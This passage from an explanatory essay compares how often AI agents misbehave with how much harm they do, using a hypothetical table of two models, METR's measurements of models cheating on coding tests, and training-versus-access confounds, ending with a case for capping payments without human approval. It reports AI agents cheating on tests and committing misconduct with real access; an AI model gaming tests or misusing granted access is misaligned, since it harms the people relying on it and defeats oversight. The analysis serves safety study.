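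METR measured how often a model cheated, and cheating on a coding test does almost no harm by itself. The harm an AI agent can do in real use depends largely on what its principal gives it access to, and companies tend to give more capable models more access. Two hypothetical models show how far frequency and harm can diverge.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per day | 1,000 | 100,000 |
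| Tasks with misconduct | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Cases of misconduct per day | 1 | 10 |
| Harm per case | 10 | 500 |
| Harm per day | 10 | 5,000 |
| Harm per task | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The newer model's rate of misconduct is a tenth of the older model's, so its developer can truthfully call it better behaved. But newspapers have ten times as many incidents to report in total, and each does 50 times as much harm because the newer model can make payments, while the older one could only draft letters. Users may still prefer the newer model. If a completed task is worth 1 with the older model and 3 with the newer one, users gain far more from the change than they lose to misconduct.

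All of the extra harm in this example could come from the newer model's greater access rather than its intelligence. The same problem arises with employees, since the people who commit the largest frauds usually hold jobs that give them access to the most money. A researcher could remove the effect of access by giving both models the same tasks, tools and permissions in a simulation, then comparing how often each misbehaved and how much damage it would have done.

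Even then, the models would differ in their training. A developer might improve its safety training between two versions, so that the more capable model behaves better for reasons unrelated to its ability. The developer might also reward the newer version more heavily for completing long tasks, which could make it behave worse. Pan and colleagues avoided this problem by training networks of different sizes on the same reward, and the comparison of Qwen3 models comes fairly close to doing the same. Comparisons between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, or between GPT-5.6 Sol and its rivals, still have this problem.

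A company that wants to connect an AI agent to its bank account needs to know how much harm the agent might do with that access, even though researchers haven't yet established whether the danger comes from the agent's intelligence or its training. The company probably can't change either, but it can limit how much money the agent can move without a person's approval.
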